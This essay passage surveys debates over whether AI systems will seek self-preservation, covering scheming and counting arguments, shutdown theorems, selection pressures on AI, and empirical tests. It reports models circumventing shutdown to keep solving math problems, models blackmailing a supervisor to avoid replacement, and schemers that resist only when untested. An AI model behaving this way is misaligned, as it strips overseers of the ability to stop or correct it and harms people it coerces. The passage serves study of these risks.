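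The parody is a good reason to distrust the strict counting argument, but it doesn't justify putting the probability of scheming at 0.1%. For that, Belrose and Pope need evidence that training disfavors schemers, which they offer only briefly. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, while a schemer has to change its behavior dramatically when a subtle cue reveals a real chance to escape. Networks also behave somewhat like collections of shallower networks, which would have trouble with long chains of if-then reasoning.

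Both considerations have some weight, but neither seems strong enough to support such a low number. Language models already respond sharply to small cues, since adding "not" to a question can reverse the right answer. And a model that writes out its reasoning can take many more steps than in a single pass through the network.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI will have a goal in the sense the counting argument requires. They describe a hospital system that generates many surgery plans and picks the one that another program rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. They argue that if the system searches through more plans, it will find ones that exploit quirks of the rating program, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than start blackmailing administrators to prevent lawsuits. In their view, an AI learns a bundle of habits, and people apply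 the label "goal" afterward if the habits fit one.

Carlsmith replied that people often act on goals they represent to themselves. For example, someone buys a plane ticket to New York because they want to go there and know the ticket will help. If an AI plans this way, its goals explain its behavior as much as a person's do. He agreed that scheming is a much stranger hypothesis for an AI that doesn't plan this way.

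### Does good generalization rule out scheming?

Carlsmith's main reply to the parody is that one failed prediction doesn't discredit uncertainty in general. Suppose Bob's city has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, along with 1,000 movie theaters, 100 golf courses and one escape room. If Bob went golfing last week, anyone who guessed that he went to a movie was wrong, but we would still know very little about where he eats. Likewise, we may learn little about networks' goals from the fact that they generalize.

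Carlsmith says that a critic who argues from generalization to honesty has to name some property that training prefers and that schemers lack. Doing equally well on old and new problems doesn't qualify, because a schemer that wants to look good would add unfamiliar numbers as well as any honest network. It would also be pursuing the same goal on the test as it did in training. Test scores are strong evidence against memorizing because a network that only memorized would fail the test, whereas a competent schemer would pass.

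Training may favor simple functions, which is a popular explanation of why networks generalize. This bias might favor schemers, because they can have almost any long-term goal, including very simple ones. Carlsmith thinks the effect is small. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and it represents at least 10,000 such concepts, then each takes up at most a millionth of the model. A schemer would save less than that, because it needs the concept anyway to represent what its trainers want. Carlsmith suspects that this advantage matters less than the disadvantage of the extra reasoning a schemer has to do.

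Carlsmith also asks what critics would put in place of indifference. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer and there is no other evidence, it seems right to spread suspicion widely, even though nobody chose the murderer by lottery. That is a fair challenge, but investigators soon find evidence that makes some residents more likely suspects than others. Carlsmith accepts that solid evidence about what training prefers would quickly outweigh the count, and says he would then be happy to give counting arguments less attention.

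### Counting parameter settings

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher whose version of the counting argument Carlsmith cites, objected instead that Belrose and Pope were counting the wrong things. They counted functions, meaning every possible way of matching answers to questions, but training adjusts parameters, and many different parameter settings can compute the same function. Hubinger thinks a valid argument has to count programs or parameter settings.

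The difference is easiest to see with programs. Suppose a program is a string of 20 bits, and a simple rule takes only 5 bits to write. The other 15 can be anything, so $2^{15}$, or 32,768, different strings carry out the simple rule. A rule that takes 15 bits leaves only 5 free, so only 32 strings carry it out. A random string is therefore 1,024 times as likely to carry out the simple rule as the longer one. There may be far more complicated rules than simple ones, but more strings carry out each simple rule. Counting this way, one would expect networks to generalize, so the parody fails.

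Belrose answered that this weakens the argument for scheming. It is clear why there might be more functions for schemers than for honest systems, but the claim that schemers also take up more of the space of parameter settings is empirical and could easily be false.

A toy version of a real experiment shows what such a claim depends on. The experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. The toy agent has two parameters, $a$ and $b$. It gives a place $a$ points if the coin is there and $b$ points if it is the end of the level, then goes to the place with the highest total. Other places score 0. In training the coin is always at the end of the level, so the agent succeeds whenever $a+b$ is positive. If both parameters start out as random numbers between −1 and 1, half of the settings that succeed in training would make the agent go to the coin if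 someone moved it, and the other half would still make it run to the end.

Now suppose $b$ can range from −2 to 2, perhaps because walls are easier for the network to detect than coins. Only a quarter of the settings that succeed in training would then produce a network that goes for the coin. The functions are the same as before, but they now take up different shares of the parameter space.

Unlike a measure over goals, a measure over starting parameters isn't an arbitrary choice, because developers draw the starting values from a distribution they picked. In principle, anyone could sample from that distribution and see which functions result. It is harder to determine whether gradient descent arrives at functions in proportion to the volume of parameter space they occupy.

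Carlsmith cites work by Chris Mingard and colleagues suggesting that gradient descent behaves roughly as if it picked parameter settings at random and kept one that fit the training data. Mingard also discusses experiments in which simpler functions had more of the starting probability, as the Levin bound, a theorem from computer science, would predict. Carlsmith hasn't looked into this work in any depth and gives it limited weight. Goldstein's poisoned networks are consistent with this account, since bad solutions can be common near a good one and still take up very little of the parameter space. But finding bad solutions doesn't by itself measure how much of the space they take up.

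These results help explain generalization, but they are about which functions networks learn. To extend them to survival, researchers would have to estimate how much of parameter space is taken up by networks that work toward a long-term goal, and they would need a way to recognize such a network. They can recognize a network that has learned addition by checking its answers, but a schemer and an honest network might give the same answers on every test anyone has run. Belrose suggested using mathematical approximations of real networks. Hubinger welcomed the idea but said it is tricky to connect low-level facts about parameters to something like deception. Neither offered a measurement of schemers in that exchange.

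The real CoinRun experiment is more encouraging than the toy version. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with the coin always at the right-hand end, it learned to run right and ignored the coin if they put it elsewhere. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed this. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay noted that a vast number of strange rules would have fit those few levels but not led the agent to the coin in new ones, and the agent learned none of them. The commenter didn't conclude that advanced AI will be safe. The rule that is simplest to learn in training may still not be the one developers want.

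### Goals compatible with training

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) extends Turner and Tadepalli's theorem to agents whose goals have to fit their training. It defines an agent's training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions that make the agent's learned actions optimal in the states it visited during training. In the original CoinRun, this set includes both rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level.

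The agent then arrives in a state it has never seen. It can shut down, which takes it to a final state where it collects a reward once. Suppose it can also go to some other new state and keep returning there. Let $V$ be the number of visits it can expect to make to that other state, with later visits counting for less. If $V$ is greater than 1, shutdown can be the best choice only if the final state has a higher reward than the other state.

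Now swap those two rewards. Writing $r$ for the rewards before the swap,

$$V\,r(\text{shutdown})\;>\;r(\text{shutdown})\;>\;r(\text{other})$$

The left-hand side is what the agent now gets from repeated visits to the other state, and the right-hand side is what it now gets for shutting down, so it avoids shutdown. Training never included either state, so the swap doesn't change what the agent should have done in training, and the new goal is also compatible with training. If there are $n$ states like this, Turner and Tadepalli's theorem implies that at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals in the set lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is 90% for nine states.

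The agent has to be patient enough for $V$ to exceed 1. Suppose the agent reaches a state on its 31st step and stays there forever. With a discount rate of 0.9, $V$ is only about 0.42, so the state doesn't count toward $n$. With a discount rate of 0.99, $V$ is about 74. More patient agents therefore have more states to prefer over shutdown.

The proof also requires that no reward be negative. This excludes goals under which most of the agent's next options are worse than doing nothing. Suppose a very patient agent can settle in any of three states, and each has an independent 90% chance of a negative reward. There is about a 73% chance that all three are negative, in which case the agent prefers to shut down.

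Another condition is that the agent can't get back from the new state to any state it saw in training. Krakovna and Kramar say this holds in CoinRun when someone moves the coin. The condition seems much less realistic for a language model, which has been trained on a great deal of text about machines facing shutdown before anybody threatens to switch it off. If the new situation resembles the old ones, training may already have determined the agent's goals in it.

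The biggest assumption is that training produces a goal at all and picks it at random from the compatible set. In the weighted sum, this gives equal weight to every goal in that set and zero weight to the rest. This is better than ignoring training, but it still applies the principle of indifference to a smaller set. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which itself argues that AI systems have a general reason to avoid human override, calls the result "analytic, not experimental" and says it moves the idealization without removing it.

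Belrose and Pope's parody applies here almost exactly. Training on 992 addition problems did not constrain the answers to the rest, just as Krakovna and Kramar's training does not constrain how rewards are arranged among new states. If the network's function had been picked at random from those that fit the training problems, the network would have failed on the rest. It succeeded because training favored some ways of extending the old answers to new problems over others. An agent would presumably also extend its goals to new situations in some pattern, and swapping the rewards of shutdown and another state may break that pattern.

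The theorem does establish that an agent can act exactly as its developers want in every situation they tried in training and still have a goal that makes it avoid shutdown later. Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and ask for work on how likely those assumptions are to hold.

### Motives learned from text

Language models first learn to predict huge amounts of human writing, and many of their motives may come from this training. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues this in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He is responding to people who expect an AI to learn from many different tasks that power is useful and then apply that lesson everywhere. He thinks they have mistaken "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof.

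Amodei objects to the hidden assumption that an AI will focus on a single narrow goal and take whatever actions best achieve it. He says Anthropic's research shows that models are much more psychologically complex. They pick up a wide range of humanlike motives, or "personas", from text, and later training mostly selects among these instead of building a new goal from nothing. Developers can also train a model in how to carry out a task, so that it doesn't have to work out for itself how to reach the goal.

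If he is right, the share of all possible goals that survival would serve matters very little, because the only goals likely enough to matter would be those found in human writing. Those goals could still include survival. Most people want to stay alive, and a model that copied this would value its own continuation without deriving it from any other goal. But people also keep promises, retire and accept other people's authority, and a model could copy that instead.

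Amodei considers misalignment a real risk, though he rejects the idea that first principles show it to be inevitable or even probable. He worries that a model might learn from science fiction to rebel, or acquire the personality of someone who enjoys power. It might also take a moral idea to an extreme, such as deciding to exterminate humanity because humans kill animals. On his account, the reasons an AI might seek power vary from model to model, and researchers have to discover them empirically.

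His critics reply that complexity won't last. According to *on the adolescence of technology*, a response to the essay, any psychological complexity in current models is only a way of coping with their limitations. As those limitations disappear, a sufficiently advanced AI should "get over it" and act in whatever way works best, as people do when they become very good at something.

Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence that wants paperclips and staples, or even a hundred different things, gives the same results as one that wants only paperclips. One reason is that some goals are easier to satisfy than others. Suppose an AI wants ten units of staples and as many paperclips as it can get. With 20 units of resources, it uses half for paperclips, but with 1,000 units, it uses 990 for paperclips. The more resources it has, the more it acts like an AI with a single goal.

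This argument works if the AI adds up the value of what it produces and at least one of its goals has no upper limit. But Amodei claims that models don't make decisions this way. A person who loves money but refuses to steal isn't weighing dollars against thefts, and getting richer doesn't weaken the refusal. The paperclip example assumes an answer to the main disagreement, which is whether an advanced AI would keep such commitments or discard them as limitations.

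### Training for long tasks

Even if a model starts out with human motives, later training might replace them. Developers increasingly train AI systems by rewarding them for finishing long tasks, and there are two arguments that this will favor systems that seek power.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an AI that has picked up a broad goal its developers didn't intend. The AI expects them to penalize bad behavior, so it behaves well during training and earns a high reward. The reward then strengthens the unintended goal, because that goal led the AI to behave well. Once the AI notices that training is over, it seeks power more directly.

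This explains how such a goal could survive training, but not why training would favor it. An honest AI that does the same work gets the same reward, and training would strengthen its goals just as much. Training would favor the unintended goal only if an AI with that goal did better in training than an honest one. It might, for example, exploit mistakes in the scoring that an honest AI would leave alone. But it might do worse if it spends effort on planning its future, as Carlsmith expects of schemers.

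The other argument is that an agent can't be good at hard, open-ended tasks without reasoning from goals to means. One critic of Amodei's essay claimed that an AI with no tendency to seek power in some form won't be powerful enough to do what people want from it. Even if someone built a capable AI without this tendency, someone else could probably build a stronger one with it.

A defender of Amodei answered with the example of a programming agent. The agent might understand that taking over the world would slightly raise the odds of finishing its software, but it wouldn't act on this because it has learned to write code, not to maximize the probability that the code gets written. Experts often work this way too, using trained judgment without calculating everything from first principles. The defender conceded that people also do things that can't be done by habit, such as landing on the moon.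 One commenter on the response to Amodei expects something in between, an AI whose main drive is to do research now, because its developers rewarded it for research, and whose longer-term aims, if it has any, are built around that drive.

Long tasks reward some instrumental reasoning. An agent that works for a week will fail its task unless it saves its progress, restarts programs that crash and avoids running out of memory, so training will favor agents that do these things. In a modest sense, such an agent already seeks to keep running and to obtain resources.

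But restarting a crashed program is very different from preventing a person from ending the task. Whether an agent that learns to do the first will also do the second probably depends on its training. The agent had no reason to learn the difference if every interruption was an accident and overcoming it always earned a reward. Developers could give it a reason by sometimes telling it to stop and rewarding it for stopping, and the coin experiment suggests that even a few such episodes could matter a great deal. An agent trained only on accidental interruptions that it was rewarded for overcoming should then resist shutdown more often than the same model did before its training on long tasks. Researchers can check this without counting goals.

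## Whether selection favors systems that seek to continue

Selection after training also affects which AI systems are running. Developers make many versions and drop most of them, and users copy the ones they like. If versions that are hard to remove or that spread themselves outlast the rest, they could become common even if training rarely produced them.

In 1970, the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ from each other, they pass their differences on, and the differences affect how many copies each one leaves. Software can meet these conditions as well as animals can.

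Suppose an AI program comes in two versions, A and B. B starts as 1% of the running copies and leaves 10% more copies than A in each round. After $t$ rounds, the ratio of B to A is

$$\frac{B_t}{A_t}=\frac{1}{99}\times 1.1^{\,t}$$

The two versions become equally common when $1.1^{\,t}=99$, which takes about 48 rounds. B reaches 99% after another 48 rounds. With an advantage of only 1%, B would need about 462 rounds to reach half.

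The calculation doesn't explain why B leaves more copies. B might hide backups of itself, or people might like it better. The calculation also assumes that nobody interferes. If developers delete 15% of B's copies in each round and none of A's, B's advantage becomes a disadvantage, because $1.1\times0.85$ is less than 1. Over the same 48 rounds, B's share falls from 1% to about 0.04%.

### Competition between companies

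Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, thinks selection will work against people. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that AI development meets all three conditions for natural selection, that selection may become a dominant force in it, and that selection tends to produce selfish behavior. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. He says we can predict this without knowing how future AI will work, just as astronomers predicted eclipses before they fully understood gravity.

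The selection comes from competition. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, while a less careful rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has more options, so it does better whenever an undetected crime is profitable. Other companies copy the rival or lose business. They also reduce human oversight to save money, and give their agents bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Building an altruistic AI doesn't solve the problem, because less altruistic AIs will outcompete it.

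How fast this happens depends on how long a round takes. Version B would need 48 rounds to reach half of the population. Hendrycks imagines AI systems changing their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour. At 1,000 rounds an hour, 48 rounds would take about three minutes. If a round is a yearly product release, they would take 48 years.

Hendrycks expects some agents to persuade their overseers that an off-switch makes the agents less reliable, or to become so entangled with power grids and financial systems that they are hard to switch off. But he bases his expectation of self-preservation on the coffee argument, which has the same gaps here. Selection doesn't depend on that argument, because a program that is hard to remove will tend to outlast one that is easy to remove, even if neither has any goals.

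His word "selfish" also covers more than survival. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, uses it for traits that expand AI systems' influence at the expense of people. Its examples include an AI manager that lays off thousands of workers, and an AI that helps people build more intelligent systems that are harder to understand. Competition could favor both of these AIs without favoring an AI that wants to continue.

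The paper says selection "may be" a dominant force, but in slides with the same title, Hendrycks (2024) says it will dominate. The stronger claim depends on how much control people keep over which AI systems get copied.

### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too, and it has produced the opposite of selfishness. They write that people have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient, and often kill dogs that attack humans or stop those dogs from breeding.

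They think Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two different senses. His premise uses Lewontin's minimal definition, which doesn't specify who or what does the selecting, but his conclusion requires blind selection, in which nobody chooses. Hendrycks sets this distinction aside because it matters little to biological theory, but it is very important for predicting whether AI will be selfish.

Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Companies decide which AI systems to develop, release and discontinue, and will probably try to weed out any that seem selfish or deceitful. AI development also differs from blind evolution because engineers can redesign a system from scratch with some idea of the result. Companies also borrow each other's improvements, so there are no separate lines of descent for selection to act on.

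Domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous. An army could select AI weapons for how well they kill, just as people have bred dogs to fight. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be a grave danger if they "went feral", reproducing without human supervision and competing for resources. Even then, selection might not be blind, because intelligent systems could plan their own evolution.

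The main weakness of the comparison is that breeders can only select against traits they notice. Suppose a company has 100 candidate models. Ninety accept shutdown, nine resist it openly, and one resists only when nobody is testing it. Tests remove the nine, so the share that resists falls from 10% to about 1%, but repeating the tests won't remove the last model.

Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI must already be selfish before it can hide its selfishness, so the objection risks assuming its conclusion. This is a good reply to the claim that selection alone makes AI systems selfish. But selection starts with differences that arose in some other way, and a few self-preserving variants could come from human text or from training on long tasks. To become common, these variants would still need an advantage over models that accept shutdown. Boudry and Friederich add that hidden selfishness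 would have to build up over many generations without designers responding effectively, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that.

### What developers select for

The engineer Eric Drexler also compares AI to domestic animals, but his argument is mostly about what selection acts on. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), he notes that animals must stay alive to reproduce, so evolution built self-preservation into them from the start. In machine learning, selection acts on a network's parameters, architecture, training procedure and data. Developers judge these by how well the resulting system does its tasks, not by whether an individual system persists. Even a bad intermediate version of a network is useful, because its errors are used to adjust the parameters, whereas an animal that dies young contributes nothing comparable.

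AI development can also preserve knowledge without preserving any individual system. Drexler describes fleets of deployed systems that share updates based on everything they experience. If one copy stops running, the others keep what it learned, so no copy has to protect itself for the knowledge to survive.

Drexler's argument is about what happens by default. He accepts that language models may sometimes copy self-preservation from human writing. Reinforcement learning, designs that maintain a goal over time, and economic pressure could also lead to self-preserving behavior. He thinks these risks come from particular choices, so designers and governments can address them. He worries more about systems that succeed at pleasing people in harmful ways, as social media algorithms do when they maximize engagement.

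His argument shows that developers don't select for persistence directly, but they could still select for it by accident. Farmers bred dairy cows for milk and got animals that also depend on human care. A company that selects agents for finishing long jobs could likewise get agents that are hard to interrupt, if the two traits are correlated.

### AI systems that nobody can use

Developers also have a reason to replace an AI that does nothing for them. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider the hope that powerful AI will be indifferent to humanity. They imagine very intelligent AI systems that leave Earth at once without harming anyone. AI companies would then go back to work on systems they could exploit, so the indifference would not last.

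Developers would also reject an AI that shuts itself down as soon as it starts, because no company could sell it. Some of the random agents in the earlier theorems preferred to shut down, so developers' choices remove some of the goals that count against greater existence. But companies also have reason to get rid of an AI that won't stop, since most customers would want one that runs when they need it and stops when they tell it to.

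Cappelen and colleagues use their argument to cast doubt on humanity's survival. In *Defending Alignment*, a published reply, Svarc objects that this requires the further premise that powerful AI will destroy humanity if it is not indifferent. Svarc sees no reason to accept that premise, because if companies have incentives to avoid building indifferent AI, they should have much stronger incentives to avoid building AI that wants to destroy humanity.

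Svarc is probably right about what companies want, but companies don't pay for all the harm they cause. Cappelen and colleagues make this point about the race to build AI, in which each developer stands to gain while everyone shares the risk. It also applies to shutdown. Suppose one design stops too easily, which costs the company $1 million a year in lost business. Another sometimes fails to stop, which costs the company $200,000 a year and everyone else $5 million. The company saves $800,000 a year by choosing the second design, although the total cost is more than five times as high.

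### Systems that already evolve

Evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and AI researcher Steels warned in *Evolvable AI* (2026) that AI systems may soon undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment. This resembles the distinction between domesticated and feral AI.

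Tierra is a digital environment in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Over many generations, it has produced parasites, deception and arms races that nobody designed. This is good evidence that selection can produce selfish software without intelligence or planning. But Tierra's programs are confined to a sandbox and have little in common with a language model.

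A more recent example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues described in 2025. It picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests whether the new version is worth keeping. The agents also get better at modifying themselves. Müller and colleagues see systems like this as moving closer to an ecosystem. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, disagrees because people chose the coding problems used as tests. An agent that protected itself would spread in this system only if doing so improved its coding score or let it cheat on the tests. Boudry adds that none of these agents reproduces on its own in the wild.

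Müller and colleagues think the comparison with domestication is too reassuring. Farmers select crops and livestock for traits such as the taste of milk, which don't affect how easy they are to control. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, the trait that lets people control other species. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control. But a chess program only chooses moves on a board, so its record is weak evidence about agents that can use computers and spend money.

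They also disagree about who does the selecting. Once a company publishes a model's parameters, anyone can copy and change the model. Some users may select for engagement or the ability to evade filters, even if the company selected for docility. Boudry replies that these users are still breeders, just as thousands of medieval farmers shaped crops without a central plan, and that their varied preferences make it less likely that all AI will evolve toward one selfish type. This reply is strong against the prediction that most AI will become self-preserving, but weaker against the prediction that some will, since an attacker might deliberately breed software that is hard to remove.

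If AI systems started to spread on their own, attempts to remove them could favor the ones best at evading removal, as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria. Suppose each cleanup removes 90% of ordinary copies but only 50% of an evasive variant. The survival rates are 10% and 50%, so the ratio of evasive to ordinary copies grows fivefold each time. If the evasive variant starts at 1% of the population, it makes up about 56% after three cleanups.

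Boudry accepts this point and thinks some AI systems will plausibly go feral eventually, through accident or malice. He expects an arms race like the one with computer viruses, which has lasted decades without a permanent winner. According to a release from HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, Müller and colleagues want humans to have complete, centralized control over AI reproduction. Boudry also thinks self-replicating agents should probably be banned, so the dispute is mostly about how near the danger is. Agents have already taken access nobody gave them, but to evolve they would also have to copy themselves over many generations and pass on whatever helped them spread.

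### Long-lived systems in a snapshot

Long-lasting systems can come to make up most of a population even if nothing copies itself or evolves. Suppose that every year companies make 100 systems that run for one year and 100 that run for nine. After nine years of steady production, 100 short-lived systems and 900 long-lived ones are running at any moment. The long-lived systems then make up 90% of the total, whether or not either kind seeks to continue.

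The same thing happens in hospitals, where patients with long stays fill a larger share of the beds on a given day than their share of admissions. This effect can make a rare kind of system look common. If one new system in ten lasts nine years and the rest last one year, the longer-lasting kind still makes up half of those running.

If resisting shutdown helps a system last, many of the AI systems in use might resist it, even if developers rarely make such systems. But resistance could also shorten a system's life. Suppose companies make equal numbers of systems that resist and systems that don't. If they remove the resistant systems after a month and keep the others for a year, only about 8% of the running systems will be resistant.

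A system's age also doesn't show why it has lasted. It may be cheap, popular or too much trouble to replace. Suppose 5% of the long-lived systems in the first example last because they obstruct removal, and the other 95% last because people keep them. The obstructive ones then make up only 4.5% of the snapshot. The snapshot is also a poor guide to the next system a company will build, which in that example has an even chance of being short-lived.

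### An AI that counts observers

An AI might also reason about its own place in a population. The self-sampling assumption is that you should reason as if you were randomly chosen from all past, present and future observers in some group. The doomsday argument uses this assumption to estimate how many observers there will ever be.

Suppose an AI counts only AI systems and believes it is number $n$ out of a final total of $N$. If it could equally well be anywhere in the order, there is a 95% chance that it is not among the first 5%. In that case $n/N$ is greater than 1/20, so

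$$P(N<20n)=95\%$$

If the AI believes it is the millionth AI ever made, it will be 95% confident that the total will never exceed 20 million. If the total doubles every year, it will pass 20 million in about 4.3 years. The AI would therefore expect something to stop or drastically slow production before then, and would see a 50% chance of this happening before the next doubling.

The result depends heavily on which observers the AI counts. If it includes the roughly 100 billion people born so far, it is about the 100 billionth observer, and its upper limit rises to 2 trillion. AI production could then keep doubling for about 21 years before reaching that limit.

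It also depends on the self-sampling assumption, which many people reject. Suppose the AI initially thinks totals of 10 million and 1 billion observers are equally likely. Under the self-sampling assumption, the AI is 100 times as likely to be observer number one million if the total is 10 million, so it becomes 99% confident in the smaller total. A rival view, the self-indication assumption, gives more weight to possibilities with more observers. This weighting favors the larger total by a factor of 100, which exactly cancels the effect and leaves the AI 50% confident in each total.

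An AI that accepted the doomsday argument would still have no direct evidence about its own lifespan. People could stop making new AI systems and leave this one running for centuries. It would have reason to expect a threat to itself only if it also believed that whatever ends AI production will probably end this AI too.

For the doomsday argument to make an AI resist shutdown, the AI must also already have a reason to continue. Suppose the argument raises the AI's estimate of its chance of being shut down soon from 10% to 50%, and the AI can prevent this by giving up 1 unit of whatever it values. If continuing is worth 5 units to it, prevention was worth only 0.5 units before but is now worth 2.5, so the AI starts to resist. It would do the same if those 5 units came from a goal that it could achieve only by running. But if continuing is worth nothing to it, either for its own sake or as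 a means, prevention is worth nothing at either probability.

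## Tests that threaten language models with shutdown or replacement

Since 2025, researchers have tested language models that people already use by giving a model a job, letting it find out that somebody is about to switch it off or replace it, and recording what it does. The tests measure shutdown avoidance, which is any behavior that prevents or delays a shutdown. This counts as self-preservation only if the model avoids shutdown in order to continue existing. Most of the disagreement about these tests is over whether they show self-preservation or only shutdown avoidance.

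### Palisade's math problems

In one of the best-known tests, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI agents, gave 13 leading models a series of math problems to solve one at a time on a computer. Partway through, a message warned the model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it got around the shutdown and answered more problems. *Existential Indifference* (Mao, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials and a highest resistance rate of 97%, which one model reached despite instructions not to interfere.

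Resistance to shutdown varied greatly between models. According to Thorstad, the three most capable ones (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of trials when the prompt gave no instruction about shutdown. When Schlatter and colleagues told the models to comply with a shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task lowered Grok 4's rate to 67%. Its rate fell to 2% only when they told it that shutdown had priority over everything else.

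Thorstad argues that the problem lies largely with Grok 4, and that the results for the other twelve models could even count as evidence against widespread resistance. That is a fair reading of the trials that included an instruction to comply with shutdown, but not of the trials without one, in which GPT-5 and o3 resisted about nine times out of ten. Most people who give an AI a task probably don't mention shutdown, so the trials without the instruction may be closer to ordinary use.

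He has better objections. The researchers told the models to finish a task and gave them no reason to think that stopping would achieve anything, so it isn't surprising that they carried on. Doing so would have hurt nobody. The tests also used only one kind of task, which is a weak basis for predicting what a future AI would do when its actions threatened a catastrophe.

### Did the models know what they were supposed to do?

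A team at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. It built its own version of the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each variant 1,000 times. The team counted Gemini as complying only if its next action was to ask for another problem, which triggered the shutdown. Saving its work or looking around the computer first counted as a failure. This standard was stricter than Palisade's, so the figures below can't be compared directly with Palisade's.

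| What the team told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and Gemini must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown has priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace Gemini, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, and the shutdown request comes after the task is finished | 100% |

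The clearer instructions had the same effect on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Neither model tried to avoid shutdown in its 500 runs. The team didn't claim to have ruled out rare resistance, and zero cases in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%.

The last two rows are the most informative. In one, Gemini learned that it would be wiped, which should have given a model that valued its own continuation more reason to resist. In the other, the shutdown came after the work was done, and such a model should still have resisted because it would stop existing either way. Gemini complied every time in both cases, as LeCun expected the coffee robot to do once it had served the coffee.

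In some of the earlier failures, Gemini did nothing after the warning, apparently because it thought this was how to accept a shutdown, so these failures weren't resistance. The clearer prompt therefore also explained that Gemini should keep asking for problems. When Gemini failed to comply after the simple warning, it always mentioned in its written reasoning a need to complete the task or avoid losing its progress.

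A member of Palisade's staff replied that the two groups mostly agree, since Palisade had never claimed to find a survival drive and also thinks the resistance comes largely from a drive to complete tasks. In its summary of the work, Palisade writes that current training seems to produce models that "go hard" at tasks and are harder to interrupt as a result. The groups still disagree about whether clear instructions solve the problem. The DeepMind team's wording worked on all three models the team tried, but these did not include Grok 4. Palisade's wording worked less well than the DeepMind team's when the team tried it in its own version of the test.

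The reply also said that with enough searching, researchers can find a prompt that removes almost any behavior, and probably one that produces it too, so it matters how hard they looked. Palisade says it found the resistance in about the second thing it tried, which suggests the behavior wasn't a rare accident of wording, at least in those models.

### Is finishing the task an innocent explanation?

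The DeepMind team presented task completion as a simpler explanation than a survival drive. One commenter objected that instrumental convergence gives the same explanation. Omohundro's chess robot has no survival drive either. On this view, the models' response to the clear instruction shows only that today's models give obedience more weight than this kind of reasoning, not that they lack the reasoning. Nobody can write an instruction against every harmful action that might help with a task.

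A member of the DeepMind team answered by distinguishing goals that a user gives the model in a prompt from goals that the model brings to every conversation. If models only have the first kind, the user can add a line saying that allowing shutdown matters more than the task. A model with a lasting goal of its own might ignore that line. The commenter thought the danger was about the same either way, because a model could conclude in each new conversation that staying on would help with its task.

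The behavior fits instrumental convergence, as the commenter says. But Gemini gave up its task as soon as the user made clear that shutdown mattered more, so it was closer to the deferential robot in the off-switch game than to the coffee robot with its fixed goal. The same model can look like either robot depending on how much information the prompt contains. The wording of an agent's instructions is therefore at least as important as its task for predicting what it will do.

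### Blackmail with no goal to protect

*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, tested 16 models in simulated workplaces. In the best-known scenario, the model learns from company emails that a supervisor will shut it down at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. The researchers had removed the acceptable ways of preventing the shutdown. According to Mao, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs.

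The model may have blackmailed the supervisor to protect its goal, which in some versions conflicted with the company's plans, as the coffee argument predicts, or it may have done so because of the threat to replace it. To separate these explanations, the researchers removed the goal and the conflict and left only the replacement. The emails now said that the new system had the same priorities and was better at the job, and most models still resorted to blackmail.

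The coffee argument doesn't explain this very well, because a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee should accept being replaced by one that fetches it better.

The models' written reasoning varied. Some wrote that shutting them down must be wrong because they had served the company well. Some expressed distrust of the supervisor because of the affair. A few simply asserted that self-preservation was critical, or cited a made-up ethical rule that permitted it. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a real desire to continue, bad reasoning about the company's interests, and distrust of the setup.

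Other models wrote that they couldn't verify the new system's priorities. An agent could reason this way even if it had no interest in its own survival. Suppose it expects to achieve 100 units of its goal if it stays, while a replacement would achieve 110 if it shares the goal and nothing if it doesn't. The agent should then step aside only if it is more than 91% sure that the replacement shares its goal, so a small doubt is enough to give it a reason to stay. But that reason alone doesn't explain blackmail, which harms someone and could easily backfire. A model that chooses blackmail must also give little weight to that harm and risk.

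Mao's simpler explanation is that the models most likely picked up self-preservation from human writing rather than deriving it from a goal. This fits Amodei's view that models learn their motives from text. Stories about a threatened employee with a secret and a deadline are familiar, and blackmail is a natural plot development in them.

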